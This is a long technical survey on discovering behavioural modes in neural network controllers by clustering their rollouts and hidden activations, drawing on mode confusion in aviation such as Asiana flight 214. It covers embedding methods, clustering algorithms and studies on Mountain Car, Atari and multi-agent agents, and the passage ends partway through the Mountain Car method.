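# Finding behavioural modes in neural network controllers by unsupervised analysis of their trajectories and hidden states

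## What counts as a behavioural mode of a learned controller

A controller is a device or program that reads measurements from a machine and determines what the machine does next. Many controllers have modes. A car's cruise control holds a chosen speed in one mode and leaves the speed to the driver in another, and an airliner's autopilot can hold an altitude or climb at a chosen rate. Engineers write these modes into the software, along with the conditions for switching between them. A neural network trained to do the same job has no modes written into it. Training adjusts thousands or millions of numerical weights until the machine performs well, and nobody specifies how many modes should result. The network may still behave as if it had several, and the people who supervise it may need to know which one is active.

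Researchers look for behavioural modes by recording the network at work and running an unsupervised algorithm, which groups the recordings by similarity without human labels. The algorithm easily produces groups, but whether they are modes depends on what "mode" means, and the literature uses the word loosely. In the strict sense, which is the one that matters to a supervisor, a mode is a stretch or region of operation in which the controller responds to its inputs by one consistent rule that differs from its rule elsewhere.

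### A small example

Mountain Car is a standard test problem in which a car with a weak engine starts in a valley and has to reach the top of the right-hand hill, usually by first rolling back and forth to gather energy. In *Discovering Behavioral Modes in Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Using Trajectory Clustering*, Remman and Lekkas (2024) trained a neural network on this problem by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network by trial and error so that it collects more reward. The reward was 100 for reaching the goal and −1 for every time step before that, so a faster climb always scored higher. The trained network, called the policy or learned controller, takes the car's position and velocity as input and outputs one number, an acceleration to the left or right.

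Remman and Lekkas then ran the policy from 100 starting states, spaced evenly over a grid of positions and velocities, and each run continued until the car reached the goal. A run, recorded as a sequence of states, actions and hidden activations, is called a rollout or trajectory. The hidden activations are the outputs, at each time step, of the units in the layers between the network's input and output. In this network the last layer before the output has 64 units, so its activations at each time step are 64 numbers, which define a point in a 64-dimensional space. A rollout traces a path through that space.

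Clustering groups points, or pieces of path, that lie close together. The result is a partition, which assigns every time step or trajectory to one cluster. Remman and Lekkas clustered pieces of path and got 17 clusters. They got 42 when they compressed the 64 dimensions to 13 before clustering. Such a compressed version is called an embedding.

Training, rollouts and clustering can all involve random choices, which are fixed at each stage by a number called a seed. A training seed fixes the network's initial weights, among other things. A rollout seed fixes random starting positions and disturbances, and a clustering seed fixes where some algorithms begin their search. Remman and Lekkas removed the randomness from their rollouts by using the grid of starts and the policy's average action at each step, but they examined only one trained policy, so a second training seed might have produced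 different results.

The Mountain Car policy doesn't need memory because it observes the car's velocity. Without the velocity reading, a single observation would not show whether the car is rolling left or right. A recurrent policy addresses this with a hidden state, an internal memory that it carries from one time step to the next. It can then act differently at two moments with identical observations because its hidden state differs.

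### Losing track of a mode

Supervisors of automation have long had trouble with modes, even those that engineers designed carefully. This problem is usually called mode confusion, which means the operator believes the system is in one mode when it is in another.

On 6 July 2013 a Boeing 777 operating as Asiana Airlines flight 214 struck a seawall while landing at San Francisco, and three of its 291 passengers died. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214* describes the sequence of events. The aircraft was too high on its approach. To descend faster, the pilot flying selected an autopilot mode that instead began a climb, because the aircraft was below the selected altitude. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and moved the thrust levers to idle. This switched the autothrottle, which manages engine power, into a mode called HOLD, in which it does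 not control airspeed. The two pilots and the observer in the cockpit all missed the change. KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, reported that Asiana later told the board the pilots had believed the autothrottle would keep the aircraft fast enough to land. The crew tried to abort the landing below 100 feet, too late for the aircraft to climb away.

Mode confusion was one of several causes. The NTSB also cited fatigue, the badly managed descent and poor monitoring of airspeed. But one contributing factor it listed was that Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training described these systems inadequately, which made a mode error more likely.

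The modes in this accident had names, and the cockpit had a display for them. Modern airliners show their active thrust, lateral and vertical modes in a strip called the flight mode annunciator (Degani, Heymann and colleagues, 2000, *Some Formal Aspects of Human-Automation Interaction*). Investigators could say afterwards which mode was active, what had triggered it and what would have ended it. According to slides from the NTSB, turning off both pilots' flight directors (the displays that give steering guidance) at the same time would have returned the autothrottle to controlling speed, but the two were never off together.

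*Modes in Supervisory Control Systems* (Degani, Kirlik and Shafto, 1995) traces mode problems to difficulty in identifying the current mode, understanding how the system behaves in it, and predicting what the next transition will bring. A learned policy has no display to help identify its current mode, and no documentation of its behaviour or transitions.

Designed systems can also have modes that their users cannot see. *Do You Know What Mode You're In?* (Andre and Degani, 1997) describes an incident in which Degani set a car's cruise control to 40 mph, later pressed the gas pedal to go 60, and drove at that speed for about ten miles. The car had no indicator to show that the cruise control was still engaged. On a downhill exit ramp, Degani released the pedal, expecting the car to coast. When the speed fell just below 40 mph, the cruise control cut in and the car sped into an empty intersection.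 Releasing the pedal had two possible outcomes in that car, and the switches looked the same in both cases, so even a driver who understood the system perfectly could not have told from the controls which outcome would follow.

Still, Andre and Degani were able to draw the state diagram of that cruise control. Bredereke and Lankenau (2004), in *Safety-Relevant Mode Confusions*, went further with a robotic wheelchair. They wrote out its safety-relevant behaviour and, separately, the behaviour its user expected, then used a program to compare the two exhaustively over roughly 100,000 states. The comparison exposed two sources of confusion that were new to them. They had used Lankenau's own expectations as the user's, and one source was the mistaken belief that the chair straightens its steering whenever it stops. A learned policy has no such written description of its behaviour, so an analyst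 has to infer its modes from the weights and from recordings of what it does.

### What researchers mean by the word

In the human-machine systems literature, Degani, Kirlik and Shafto define a mode as "the system's manner of behavior". A component can be in only one mode at a time, and the status of a whole machine is the vector of its components' active modes. In a 1999 paper, the same researchers tightened the definition to "a machine configuration that corresponds to a unique behavior", as quoted by Bredereke and Lankenau.

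It is hard to decide when two behaviours differ. For Bredereke and Lankenau, two configurations are different modes only if the machine may act differently from then on in a way that affects safety. Without this restriction, almost any two internal states would count as separate modes, since some sequence of inputs would lead to different behaviour. They also judge the machine from outside, as its user does, whereas Degani's group starts from the internal configuration. This distinction is fairly minor for an autopilot but matters a good deal for a neural network, because clusters of hidden activations are differences inside the machine. A difference that never affects the actions, now or later, is not a mode to the person supervising.

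A display label is not enough to identify a mode either, because one label can cover two modes. Degani and colleagues had to split an autopilot mode called "Vertical Speed" into one mode in which the aircraft climbs to a target altitude and levels off, and another in which it climbs with no target. Setting the altitude dial to a value the climbing aircraft has already passed switches the autopilot from the first to the second.

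Studies of learned policies define modes more loosely. Remman and Lekkas define behaviour modes as "consistent approaches or tactics" for the situations a policy encounters. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Behavioral Mode Switching Using Optimal Control* (Remman, Kristiansen and Lekkas, 2024) defines them as regions of hidden activation space, together with the behaviour that occurs there. Neither definition requires a mode to last, or the rule that links inputs to actions to change at the mode's border.

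The looser definition can give implausibly high counts. According to a 2004 report by Boeing researchers, quoted in AeroSafety World (2008), a typical transport aircraft has about 25 thrust, lateral and vertical modes. The finer analysis of Mountain Car gave 42 clusters for a policy with two inputs and one output. That policy is unlikely to have more modes than the aircraft in any sense an operator would recognise.

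### Phases, regions and ways of responding

"Mode" refers to at least three different things in this literature, and a clustering algorithm can return any of them.

"Behavioural mode" can refer to a phase, a stage in a repeating cycle. The standard example is foot contact in the gait of HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. Remman and colleagues report another example in a simulated lunar lander, where one policy got stuck hovering and never landed. They found four separate groups of points in an embedding of the policy's hidden activations and described it as cycling between four behavioural modes. A person watching the lander would have seen only hovering. The network may well compute something different in each group, but the groups look like stages of a single activity.

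A mode can also mean a region of state space, which is a range of situations the machine can be in. In the same lunar lander study, the lander under a different policy fell straight down and crashed without ever firing its main engine. Remman and colleagues found a successful landing whose hidden activations had started out close to those of the failed run, then computed a sequence of actions that steered the failing lander toward a state from the successful run. The episode then ended in a landing, and the total reward rose from −115 to +241. They call this switching the policy's behavioural mode, but the intervention changed the lander's position, angle and speed, not the policy. A controller that applies one rule everywhere can also crash from one state and land from another, so the experiment does not show whether the mode changed or only the situation.

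A bit of algebra makes the difference plain. Suppose a controller returns a cart to the centre of a track with a force

a = −kx,

where x is the cart's distance to the right of the centre and k is a fixed positive number. On the right side the force points left, and on the left side it points right. Clustering the actions may well give two tidy groups, though the rule is the same throughout. Now suppose that k drops to a tenth of its value whenever some internal flag is on. The same displacement then produces a much weaker force, and it goes on doing so until the flag clears. That is a persistent way of responding, and it is what HOLD was on flight 214: airspeed fell, and the autothrottle added no power.

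Only this last kind resembles a mode that an operator must track. Phases usually pass too quickly for anyone to follow one by one, and the operator only needs to supervise the whole cycle. A region of state space is often visible on the instruments, as altitude and speed are, but a way of responding can stay hidden until something tests it. Flight 214 had been flying too fast and had only just slowed to the proper 137 knots when it passed 500 feet. Until then, an autothrottle in its speed-controlling mode would presumably have kept the power low as well. The two modes behaved differently only when the speed kept falling. An analyst who had clustered only airspeed and thrust from the earlier minutes might have found no difference between them.

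Whether a learned policy can have a mode of this kind depends partly on its architecture. A policy without memory or deliberate randomness computes its action from the current observation alone, a = π(o), where π is the policy and o the observation, so any mode must correspond to some region of the observations. It can still be a mode in the strict sense if the rule changes from region to region. For example, a lander might correct its tilt sharply near the ground and hardly at all higher up. If the policy also observes something that changes slowly and that the operator does not watch, such as the weight of a load, its responses to everything else can shift for minutes at a time. The action of a recurrent policy also depends on its hidden state h, a = π(o, h), and h can alter the response while every observation stays the same. Memory has the same effect in the example of the cruise control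 on the exit ramp, although no engineer put the recurrent policy's memory there for that purpose.

### Two questions and a procedure

A discovered set of modes has to meet two criteria. It should reappear when someone repeats the work with another clustering seed, fresh rollouts or a retrained network, and it should match what operators perceive. The Mountain Car analysis has trouble with the first criterion, since changing the embedding raised the number of clusters for the same policy from 17 to 42. Remman and Lekkas prefer the finer partition because behaviour within its clusters looked more uniform to them, but this is a judgement by eye. Meeting one criterion does not guarantee meeting the other. Phases and regions can reappear in every rerun and still mean nothing to an operator, and operators, who work with simplified models of automation, may perceive a regime that the controller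 does not have. A mismatch can also be the most valuable result of the analysis, if the mode is real and the operator does not know it exists.

The procedure for finding modes is roughly the same across studies, though few carry out every step. The analyst first records rollouts that cover the conditions of interest and chooses what to compare: states, actions, hidden activations, the recurrent hidden state or some mixture of them. To find candidate modes, the analyst can cluster time steps or whole trajectories, cut each rollout into segments over time, or use options (sub-policies with rules for when they start and end) and skills (behaviours selected by a latent variable given to the policy). The analyst then decides how many modes the data support, which may be only one, and tests whether the controller responds differently in each. Next, the analyst checks whether the modes reappear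 with new seeds, other methods and retrained controllers. Last, the analyst compares the modes that reappear with operator regimes, the categories of system behaviour that the person supervising the controller distinguishes.

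## Collecting rollouts and choosing what to compare

Before running any algorithm, the analyst must choose which situations to put the controller in and which numbers from each rollout to compare. Much of the result depends on these two choices. For example, clustering cannot find a mode that never occurs in the recordings.

### Which rollouts to record

A natural first step is to record normal operation, starting the controller as it would start in service and letting it run. The recordings show roughly what a supervisor would see, in the right proportions, but they may miss rare conditions. If a condition arises in one rollout in 1,000, 100 rollouts have only about a 10% chance of containing it, and the analyst needs about 3,000 for a 95% chance. Even then, the few examples would probably end up in a larger cluster.

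Starting rollouts from a grid of states covers more of the state space. In *Emergent behavior and neural dynamics in artificial agents tracking turbulent plumes* (2021), Singh, van Breugel and colleagues trained recurrent networks to follow a simulated odour to its source, as a flying insect does. They tested each network from 240 starting conditions, which combined 15 positions, 8 headings and 2 moments in the simulation. They then analysed equal numbers of successful and failed flights, which gave them plenty of data on lost agents but meant that the share of time in each behaviour no longer showed how common it would be in ordinary use. A grid can also place the agent in states it would never reach by itself. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing trained policies only in states that the policies reach on their own.

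The analyst can also search for starting states that reveal unusual behaviour. *Learning from the Test* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026) used programs that make small changes to a starting state, run the policy, and keep the starts that produce unusual or poor behaviour. The search found about 77 starts from which a policy for balancing a pole on a cart failed, even though that policy averaged 495.7 points out of 500. The resulting sample is even more skewed than one from a grid, so the analyst should keep it separate from the recordings of normal operation.

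Many policies output a probability for each action, and the analyst has to choose between sampling from those probabilities and always taking the average or most likely action. Removing the randomness, as Remman and Lekkas did, makes rollouts repeatable, but it can also create behaviour that the policy would otherwise hardly show. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) gives an example from the video game Breakout, where the player must press "Fire" to launch a new ball after losing a life. An agent that always takes its top-rated action will wait forever if it rates another action higher at that moment. Clustering those rollouts would yield a large and very stable "waiting" mode, even though a little randomness would have ended the wait within seconds. With averaging, a policy that passes an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right half the time would steer straight into it. The safest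 choice is to record the controller as it will be used in practice.

Some modes appear only when an operator intervenes. On flight 214, the autothrottle went into HOLD only after the pilot moved the thrust levers, so recordings made without a pilot would never have contained that mode. An analyst can script such interventions by taking over for a few seconds and then handing back control, or by changing the target mid-run. The log should then contain both the command the machine received and the one the policy would have sent. With a recurrent policy, it also matters whether the hidden state keeps updating during the takeover, because the policy resumes from the hidden state it has when the operator hands back control.

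### Four kinds of data

Studies compare states, statistics of the actions over a short window, the activations of a feedforward network (one without memory), or the hidden state of a recurrent network. Each kind of data separates some modes and merges others. The examples below reuse the cart from the previous section (a = −kx, with k sometimes cut to a tenth).

| Data | Two modes it separates | Two modes it merges |
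|---|---|---|
| States | A lander's sharp tilt correction near the ground and its weak correction higher up, because the altitude differs | The cart's strong and weak centring force, whenever the cart is in the same place |
| Action statistics | The cart's strong and weak force, if it wanders equally far in both, because the force varies ten times as much | An autothrottle that is controlling speed and one in HOLD, while the aircraft is too fast and both leave the power at idle |
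| Feedforward activations | The final climb and the change of direction that Remman and Lekkas identified in Mountain Car | The cart's strong and weak force, if separate software weakens the command after it leaves the network |
| Recurrent hidden state | Following a plume through a gap in the odour and circling after losing it, though neither agent smells anything at that moment | The short, irregular search in between and either of those two, because its hidden states have no clear region of their own |

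States are the easiest to interpret, since a supervisor can usually see them too, but a cluster of states shows only where the machine was. In a feedforward network without randomness, the same observation always produces the same activations, so activations cannot distinguish two moments with identical observations. But training tends to stretch the differences that affect the action and shrink some of the others, so two situations that are close together in the raw data can be farther apart in the activations.

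The recurrent hidden state does add something, because it depends on the past. In the plume-tracking networks each new hidden state is

hₜ = tanh(W_h hₜ₋₁ + W_x xₜ + b),

where xₜ is the current observation, hₜ₋₁ the previous hidden state, and W_h, W_x and b are weights that training sets. Singh and colleagues divided the flights into "tracking", "recovering" and "lost", mainly by the time since the agent last smelled the odour. In plots of the hidden state, "tracking" and "lost" occupied distinct but overlapping regions, and in four of the five agents "lost" traced a repeating loop.

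This is weaker evidence for modes than it sounds. The three labels were based on the time since the last odour, not on clustering, and the hidden state encodes that time, so some agreement between the labels and the hidden state was inevitable. However, that time was always among the two most useful variables for predicting an agent's next action, so the memory of it is evidently related to the response.

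### Windows, scaling and distance

A single time step is rarely enough to identify a mode, so analysts often summarise a window of w consecutive steps. For a walking robot, windows much shorter than one stride will pick out phases of the gait, while windows that cover several strides average over them. If a mode lasts fewer than w steps, however, any window that includes it also includes steps from other modes.

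Windows can also produce spurious modes. Each switch between modes leaves w − 1 windows that contain steps from both. If the action is 0 in one mode and 1 in the other, the average over each window climbs gradually from 0 to 1 across the switch, and an algorithm told to find three clusters may return a "transition" mode that is only an artefact of averaging. Neighbouring windows also share most of their steps when they overlap, so they look alike, and clusters seem to persist even when the underlying data are noise.

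One controller may need several window lengths. Singh and colleagues chose theirs by testing which moving averages best matched the hidden state. The best window was about 7 steps (0.3 seconds) for odour strength, with an R² of 0.91, and about 47 steps (1.9 seconds) for how often the agent met the odour, with a much looser match (R² of 0.59).

Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) also used a 7-step window in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*. They built ForageWorld, a simulated landscape of 96 by 96 squares in which an agent has to find food and water, sleep, and avoid predators while seeing only the squares around it. The agents were recurrent networks with 512 hidden units. For the analysis, the researchers ran the agents in arenas not used in training, with the weights frozen so that further training could not change behaviour during a run. They logged the hidden state, action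 and surroundings at every step.

The researchers looked for modes by running a clustering program developed for animal tracking data on only two features of the agent's path, turning angle and step size. The program identified short-range, mid-range and long-range movement states. Short-range movement tended to occur around food and eating, and mid-range movement often coincided with predators. The researchers then fitted decision trees to find which variables best predicted switches between states. The main predictors included the agent's food level, its uncertainty about its own position, the presence of predators and the number of cows (the food) nearby.

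These could be three modes, but a single rule could produce the same pattern. An agent that stays beside food and moves away from predators will make short movements in one place and longer ones in another without any change in how it responds. Three of the four predictors describe things the agent observes directly, which fits the single-rule explanation. Turning angle and step size also cannot distinguish a sleeping agent from one that stands still for another reason, and the agents slept on about 26% of steps. A 7-step window is too short to show a whole foraging trip, since the agents ate only about once every 95 steps.

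Clustering the hidden states instead might have caused a different problem, because the clusters could easily have corresponded to parts of the map rather than to behaviours. The researchers could decode an agent's position from its hidden state, including its position 50 to 100 steps in the past or future. They had trained these agents to estimate their own position, and without that extra task the decoding was no better than chance.

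Scaling decides how much each variable counts. The usual measure of distance between two points x and y is Euclidean,

d(x, y) = √Σᵢ(xᵢ − yᵢ)²,

where i runs over the variables. If two moments of a flight differ by 50 metres in altitude and 0.2 radians in tilt, altitude contributes 2,500 to the sum and tilt contributes 0.04. The clusters will be bands of altitude. Dividing each variable by its standard deviation corrects this, but it also gives a sensor that records only noise the same weight as the altimeter. When an analyst mixes data types, 64 rescaled activations will swamp two rescaled actions. Angles need separate treatment, because 359° and 1° are nearly the same heading but very different numbers; their sines and cosines avoid the jump.

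Whole trajectories differ in length, which rules out a simple step-by-step comparison. Dynamic time warping pairs the steps of two trajectories in order, matching one step to several where needed, so that the total distance between paired steps is as small as possible. This makes the comparison less sensitive to speed. If the data contain only positions, a slow approach and a fast one along the same path look almost identical.

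He and colleagues used this distance to group trajectories, merging the closest ones first and stopping at a chosen fraction of the largest merging distance. For Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, a threshold of 10% gave about 1,030 behavioural patterns, 20% gave 94 and 30% gave 57. For the two-legged Walker2D, the 10% threshold gave about 1,506 patterns from the roughly 1,543 starts the search had found, so nearly every trajectory must have been its own cluster. All the trajectories came from starts where a rival agent had earned more reward, so even a sensible number of clusters would not describe normal operation.

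### Grouping by rule instead of appearance

Two stretches of behaviour can look different and still follow one rule, as the cart does on the left and right of its track. Hu, Wang and Du (2025), in *Policy-Based Trajectory Clustering in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, group trajectories by the policy that could have generated them. Their objective is to maximise

J(W, θ) = Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ Σₕ log P(aᵢₕ | sᵢₕ, θⱼ).

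The subscripts i, j and h index trajectories, clusters and time steps, and sᵢₕ and aᵢₕ are the state and action at step h of trajectory i. Each cluster has its own small network with weights θⱼ, and wᵢⱼ is 1 if trajectory i belongs to cluster j and 0 otherwise. The score is high when every trajectory's actions are probable under its own cluster's network. The algorithm starts from a random assignment. It then trains each network to imitate the trajectories in its cluster, reassigns each trajectory to the cluster whose network makes its actions most probable, and repeats these two steps until no trajectory changes cluster.

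Hu and colleagues tried this on recordings of four simulated robots. For each robot, the recordings mixed runs by a mediocre policy and an expert one. They measured how well the method's groups matched the policies that produced the runs, using normalised mutual information, which ranges from 0 to 1. The scores were between 0.92 and 0.99, but for one robot, grouping the runs by total reward alone reached 0.97. The four-legged Ant is a better test because grouping by total reward scored only 0.05 there, compared with 0.92 for the new method. In another task, three policies differed only near the start of a path, and the method's score fell to 0.12. A single network could imitate all three with little error, so the algorithm gained almost nothing by separating them.

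The same thing would happen with the modes of a single controller. A policy without memory is one function that accounts for all its actions, so a single cluster reaches the top score if its network is flexible enough. To find modes in such a policy, the analyst has to restrict each cluster to something simple, such as a linear rule, and the number of modes then depends on how simple that rule is. Recurrent policies are more promising because they can respond differently to the same observation, which no single memoryless network can imitate. In either case, the analyst would first have to cut the rollouts into pieces, since the method assigns whole trajectories to clusters.

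Even with perfect data, more than one clustering may be correct. Hu and colleagues describe a task with four numbered balls that change places among four fixed positions. Each of four experts always fetches the ball with its own number. From almost every random initialisation, the algorithm found four policies that each went to a particular position. Both sets of policies explain the recordings equally well, but going to a fixed position is easier to learn. An operator who thinks in terms of ball numbers would not recognise these clusters.

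Action frequencies are a more common trap. The overall frequency of an action a is

p(a) = Σₛ p(s) π(a | s),

where p(s) is how often the controller meets state s and π(a | s) is how likely it is to take the action there. A change in p(s) alone is enough to change p(a). A racing driver brakes more often on a twisting circuit than on a fast one, without driving by a different rule.

Kang and Narasimhan (2026), in *Implicit Neural Representations of Individual Behavior*, tested how far such shortcuts can be mistaken for recognising the policy itself. They computed a code for each unlabelled episode, then checked whether a simple classifier could identify the policy from the code. On a standard set of Hopper recordings, all four of their main methods scored 100%. They attribute such easy success to policies of different skill visiting different states, which lets a method tell them apart by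 the states alone. They then made longer recordings and chose test moments by how similar the policies' actions were. On the longest set, three methods that summarise the history of states and actions fell to 76%, 62% and 50%. The fourth, which fits a function from states to actions to each episode, stayed at 100%. The result rests on only two seeds per method.

Frequencies still carry some information. Kang and Narasimhan also counted how often each of 64 types of state-action pair occurred in Formula 1 data. Those counts identified the driver, out of 21, 12% of the time, compared with 5% by chance and only 19% for the fitted functions. But a difference in frequencies may come from the driver or from the track, and the counts alone do not show which. Anyone who finds clusters in action statistics should first check whether the clusters also cover different states.

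One could instead compare how much each input contributed to an action. Coletta, Vyetrenko and Balch (2023) did this in *K-SHAP* for anonymous stock-market orders, which outsiders cannot link to a trader. They trained one network to imitate all the traders together, computed how much each input contributed to the network's output for every order, and clustered the contributions. By their measures, this did about twice as well as earlier methods. But the clusters can still reflect differences in the inputs rather than in the rule. For the cart, the contribution of position is −k(x − x̄), where x̄ is the average position, so the two sides of the track would still form separate clusters even though the cart follows a single rule.

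### Teams of controllers

When several controllers act together, a mode can belong to one of them or to the whole team. *Beyond Rewards* (Omidshafiei, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that searches for both kinds of mode. It needs only the recorded states and actions, so it works on controllers whose activations the analyst cannot see.

One network reads a whole trajectory and produces a code for the team and a code for each agent. A second network is trained to reproduce each agent's actions from the state and that agent's code. This objective is similar to that of Hu and colleagues, but it uses a continuous code instead of a cluster number. A penalty keeps the agents' codes close to what the team's code predicts.

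In one test, two agents could each go to region A or region B, and they earned a reward unless both chose B. Each agent's codes showed two behaviours, but the team's codes formed three main clusters because the trained teams had not settled on the unrewarded combination. In another test, one agent moved a simulated robot's back leg and a second moved its front leg. Two of the robot's gaits had similar codes for the back leg and very different ones for the front, and the video frames showed the same pattern. A version without separate agent codes reproduced actions much less accurately, but its clusters were about equally tight, so the agent codes seem to help more with identifying which agent differs than with the clustering itself.

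Omidshafiei and colleagues also mixed rollouts from four saved versions of OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents, which OpenAI had labelled with descriptions such as "fort building" and "ramp use", and the clusters corresponded well to these labels. But the four versions came from different stages of training, and telling them apart is easier than finding modes within one version. The researchers had also modelled the team codes as a mixture of separate groups because that tends to produce visible clusters. Each trajectory gets a single team code, so a team that changes tactics halfway through has one code for both halves.

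## Clustering hidden activations and whole trajectories

Researchers began grouping hidden activations around 2015, in networks that played Atari video games. At first they did most of it by eye.

### Maps of a game-playing network

Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016), in *Graying the black box*, studied deep Q-networks, which take recent frames of a game as input and estimate how much reward each joystick action would eventually bring. The researchers recorded the 512 activations of the last hidden layer at 120,000 game states and compressed them into a two-dimensional map with one point per state. They coloured the points by features such as the ball's position or the remaining oxygen, clicked on points to see the matching screen, and marked out groups that seemed to have something in common.

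The map of Breakout was the most suggestive. In this game a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, and a good player digs a tunnel at one side so that the ball can bounce around above the wall. Zahavy and colleagues found three groups in which the network was digging the tunnel. Play stayed in those groups until the tunnel was open, then passed through a single narrow point on the map into the others. Tunnel digging therefore lasts and has a recognisable end, as a mode should. But the three groups differed only in the ball's position and direction, so they were regions of state space. The map also can't show whether the network responds differently once the tunnel is open, because the change on the screen would alter the activations anyway.

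One small group came from a bug in the emulator that sometimes let the ball through a nearly finished tunnel. The network assigned these states values as high as for states with a finished tunnel. Nobody was looking for the bug, and such maps are probably most useful for finding problems like this.

The researchers then automated the grouping with a version of k-means, an algorithm that assigns each point to the nearest of k centres, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats. Ordinary k-means ignores the order of the points. Theirs assigned time step t to the cluster i that minimises

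Σⱼ ‖xⱼ − μᵢ‖², with j running from t − w to t + w,

where xⱼ is the data at step j and μᵢ is the centre of cluster i. A step joins a cluster only if its neighbours in time are also close to that centre, which removes brief flickers between clusters. The data were the map coordinates plus the network's own estimate of future reward. On Breakout, the automatic clusters agreed with the ones drawn by hand, although both came from the same map.

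As a check, Zahavy and colleagues built 10,000 models from random clusters, and none scored better than the chosen model on all their criteria. This test is easy to pass, because consecutive game states have similar activations, so almost any division of the map into compact patches would beat random labels. In another test, they stopped a run when its transitions between clusters began to resemble those of low-scoring runs. The runs that were never stopped scored above the average of all test runs, by 36% in Breakout, 20% in Seaquest and 4.7% in Pacman. Nobody took over the stopped runs, so the gain comes from leaving them out of the average, but it shows that the clusters carry some information about when play is going badly.

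Such a map also describes only one network. *An Atari Model Zoo* (2018) points out that it is unclear how to use one to compare several agents, since each agent has its own activations.

### What an embedding keeps and distorts

Analysts compress activations before clustering partly because distance is less informative in high dimensions, where a point's nearest and farthest neighbours can be almost equally far away. Each compression method loses different information.

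Principal component analysis (PCA) rotates the data so that the first axis lies along the direction of greatest variance, the second along the direction of greatest remaining variance, and so on. It then keeps only the first few axes. Dropping the other axes can shorten the distance between two points but never lengthen it, so points that are far apart in the embedding are also far apart in the original data, but points that look close may differ along a dropped axis.

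Dropping low-variance directions can hide rare modes. Suppose 63 of 64 units each have a variance of 1, and the last is a flag that equals 1 on 1% of time steps and 0 otherwise, independently of the other units. The flag's variance is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099, or about 0.016% of the total. An analyst who keeps 99.9% of the variance may well discard the flag, even if it cuts the controller's response to a tenth whenever it is on.

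t-SNE, the method behind the Atari maps, tries to keep neighbours together and largely gives up on longer distances. It first converts the distances from each point i into probabilities,

p(j | i) ∝ exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²),

so that near points get high values and far points get values close to zero. It then arranges the points in two or three dimensions so that a similar set of probabilities, computed from the new positions, matches the old ones as closely as possible. The width σᵢ is set separately for each point, to give every point roughly the same effective number of neighbours. Dense groups therefore spread out and sparse ones shrink, and neither the size of an island on the map nor the width of the gap beside it means much. Since consecutive time steps are usually neighbours, a single long rollout can form an island of its own. It is worth checking how many rollouts contribute to each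 island before calling it a mode.

UMAP instead links near neighbours in a network and lays out that network. It is usually faster than t-SNE and sometimes preserves the overall arrangement better, but gaps and densities in its plots need the same caution.

PaCMAP, which Remman and Lekkas used on Mountain Car, tries to preserve the overall arrangement as well as the neighbourhoods. It chooses three sets of pairs and moves the points to minimise

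w₁ Σ d/(10 + d) + w₂ Σ d/(10,000 + d) + w₃ Σ 1/(1 + d),

where d is the squared distance between the two points of a pair in the embedding. The first sum runs over near neighbours and pulls them together. The second runs over pairs at moderate distances and pulls on them more gently, which helps to hold the overall layout in place. The third runs over pairs that are not neighbours and pushes them apart. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ change as the optimisation proceeds. A method that pulls neighbours together and pushes other points apart can easily turn a slight thinning in the data into a clear gap, and a clustering algorithm will then find the gap.

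### How clustering algorithms differ

K-means always returns the number of clusters the analyst requested, so that number may be poor evidence about the policy. In one task from *From Foresight to Forethought* (2025), the researchers trained a robot on 50 demonstrations of grasping a cup by the rim and 50 of grasping it by the handle. They sampled 100 action plans at a time from the policy and grouped them into six "modes" using k-means with dynamic time warping as the distance. Six is a sensible number of candidates for a later program to choose from, but the demonstrations showed only two ways of grasping.

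Density-based algorithms such as DBSCAN take a neighbourhood radius, ε, and a minimum number of neighbours. A point with enough neighbours within ε is a core point, and core points that are neighbours join the same cluster, so clusters can have any shape. A point with too few neighbours joins a cluster if it is within ε of a core point. Otherwise the algorithm labels it noise. HDBSCAN can also handle clusters of different densities. *Emergent Neural Automaton Policies* (2026) applies HDBSCAN to features from a robot policy's encoder to look for task modes such as reaching, grasping and aligning.

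When each point is a time step, density largely measures how long the controller stays in a region. A robot that pauses before each grasp will produce a dense cluster at the pause, while an important but quick manoeuvre may be labelled as noise.

A mixture model treats the data as draws from several overlapping clusters, usually Gaussian, and estimates each cluster's position, shape and share of the data. A point between two clusters gets a probability of belonging to each, which suits a controller that changes its behaviour gradually. A Dirichlet process mixture also infers the number of clusters from the data, though the number it finds depends on the assumed cluster shape.

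| Algorithm | What happens to isolated points | A false mode it can produce |
|---|---|---|
| K-means | They join the nearest centre | A slice of one continuous range of behaviour |
| DBSCAN and HDBSCAN | They become noise | A place where the controller merely lingers |
| Gaussian mixture | The most probable cloud absorbs them | One of several clouds that together cover a single curved group |
| Agglomerative clustering, which merges the closest groups first | They stay as clusters of one if merging stops early | A handful of odd moments that never merged with the rest |

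### Mountain Car, step by step

The Mountain Car study combines several of these choices. Remman and Lekkas ran PCA on the 64 activations to decide how many dimensions to keep, and found that 13 components accounted for 99.9% of the variance, a threshold they had set by trial and error. They used PCA only to choose this number, and made the 13-dimensional embedding with PaCMAP.

PaCMAP has a parameter that sets how many neighbours to use for each point. Remman and Lekkas tried many values, plotted the two-dimensional embedding for each, and chose the value that separated the data most clearly while keeping the trajectories in order. This is a reasonable way to get a readable plot, but it favours embeddings with clear gaps, which makes the next step more likely to find many clusters.

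That step used TRACLUS, an algorithm designed for data such as hurricane tracks. It cuts each trajectory at points where the course changes quickly and replaces the stretches between the cuts with straight line segments. It then groups the segments with a modified DBSCAN. The distance between two segments combines how far apart they lie sideways, how far one is displaced along the other, and the angle between them. Two rollouts can therefore share a cluster for part of their length and separate later, which is impossible when an algorithm clusters whole trajectories.

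The neighbourhood size ε came from a rule based on entropy, a measure of how evenly something is spread. If |N(i)| is the number of segments within ε of segment i, counting itself, the rule sets

pᵢ = |N(i)| / Σⱼ |N(j)|

and picks the ε that minimises

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

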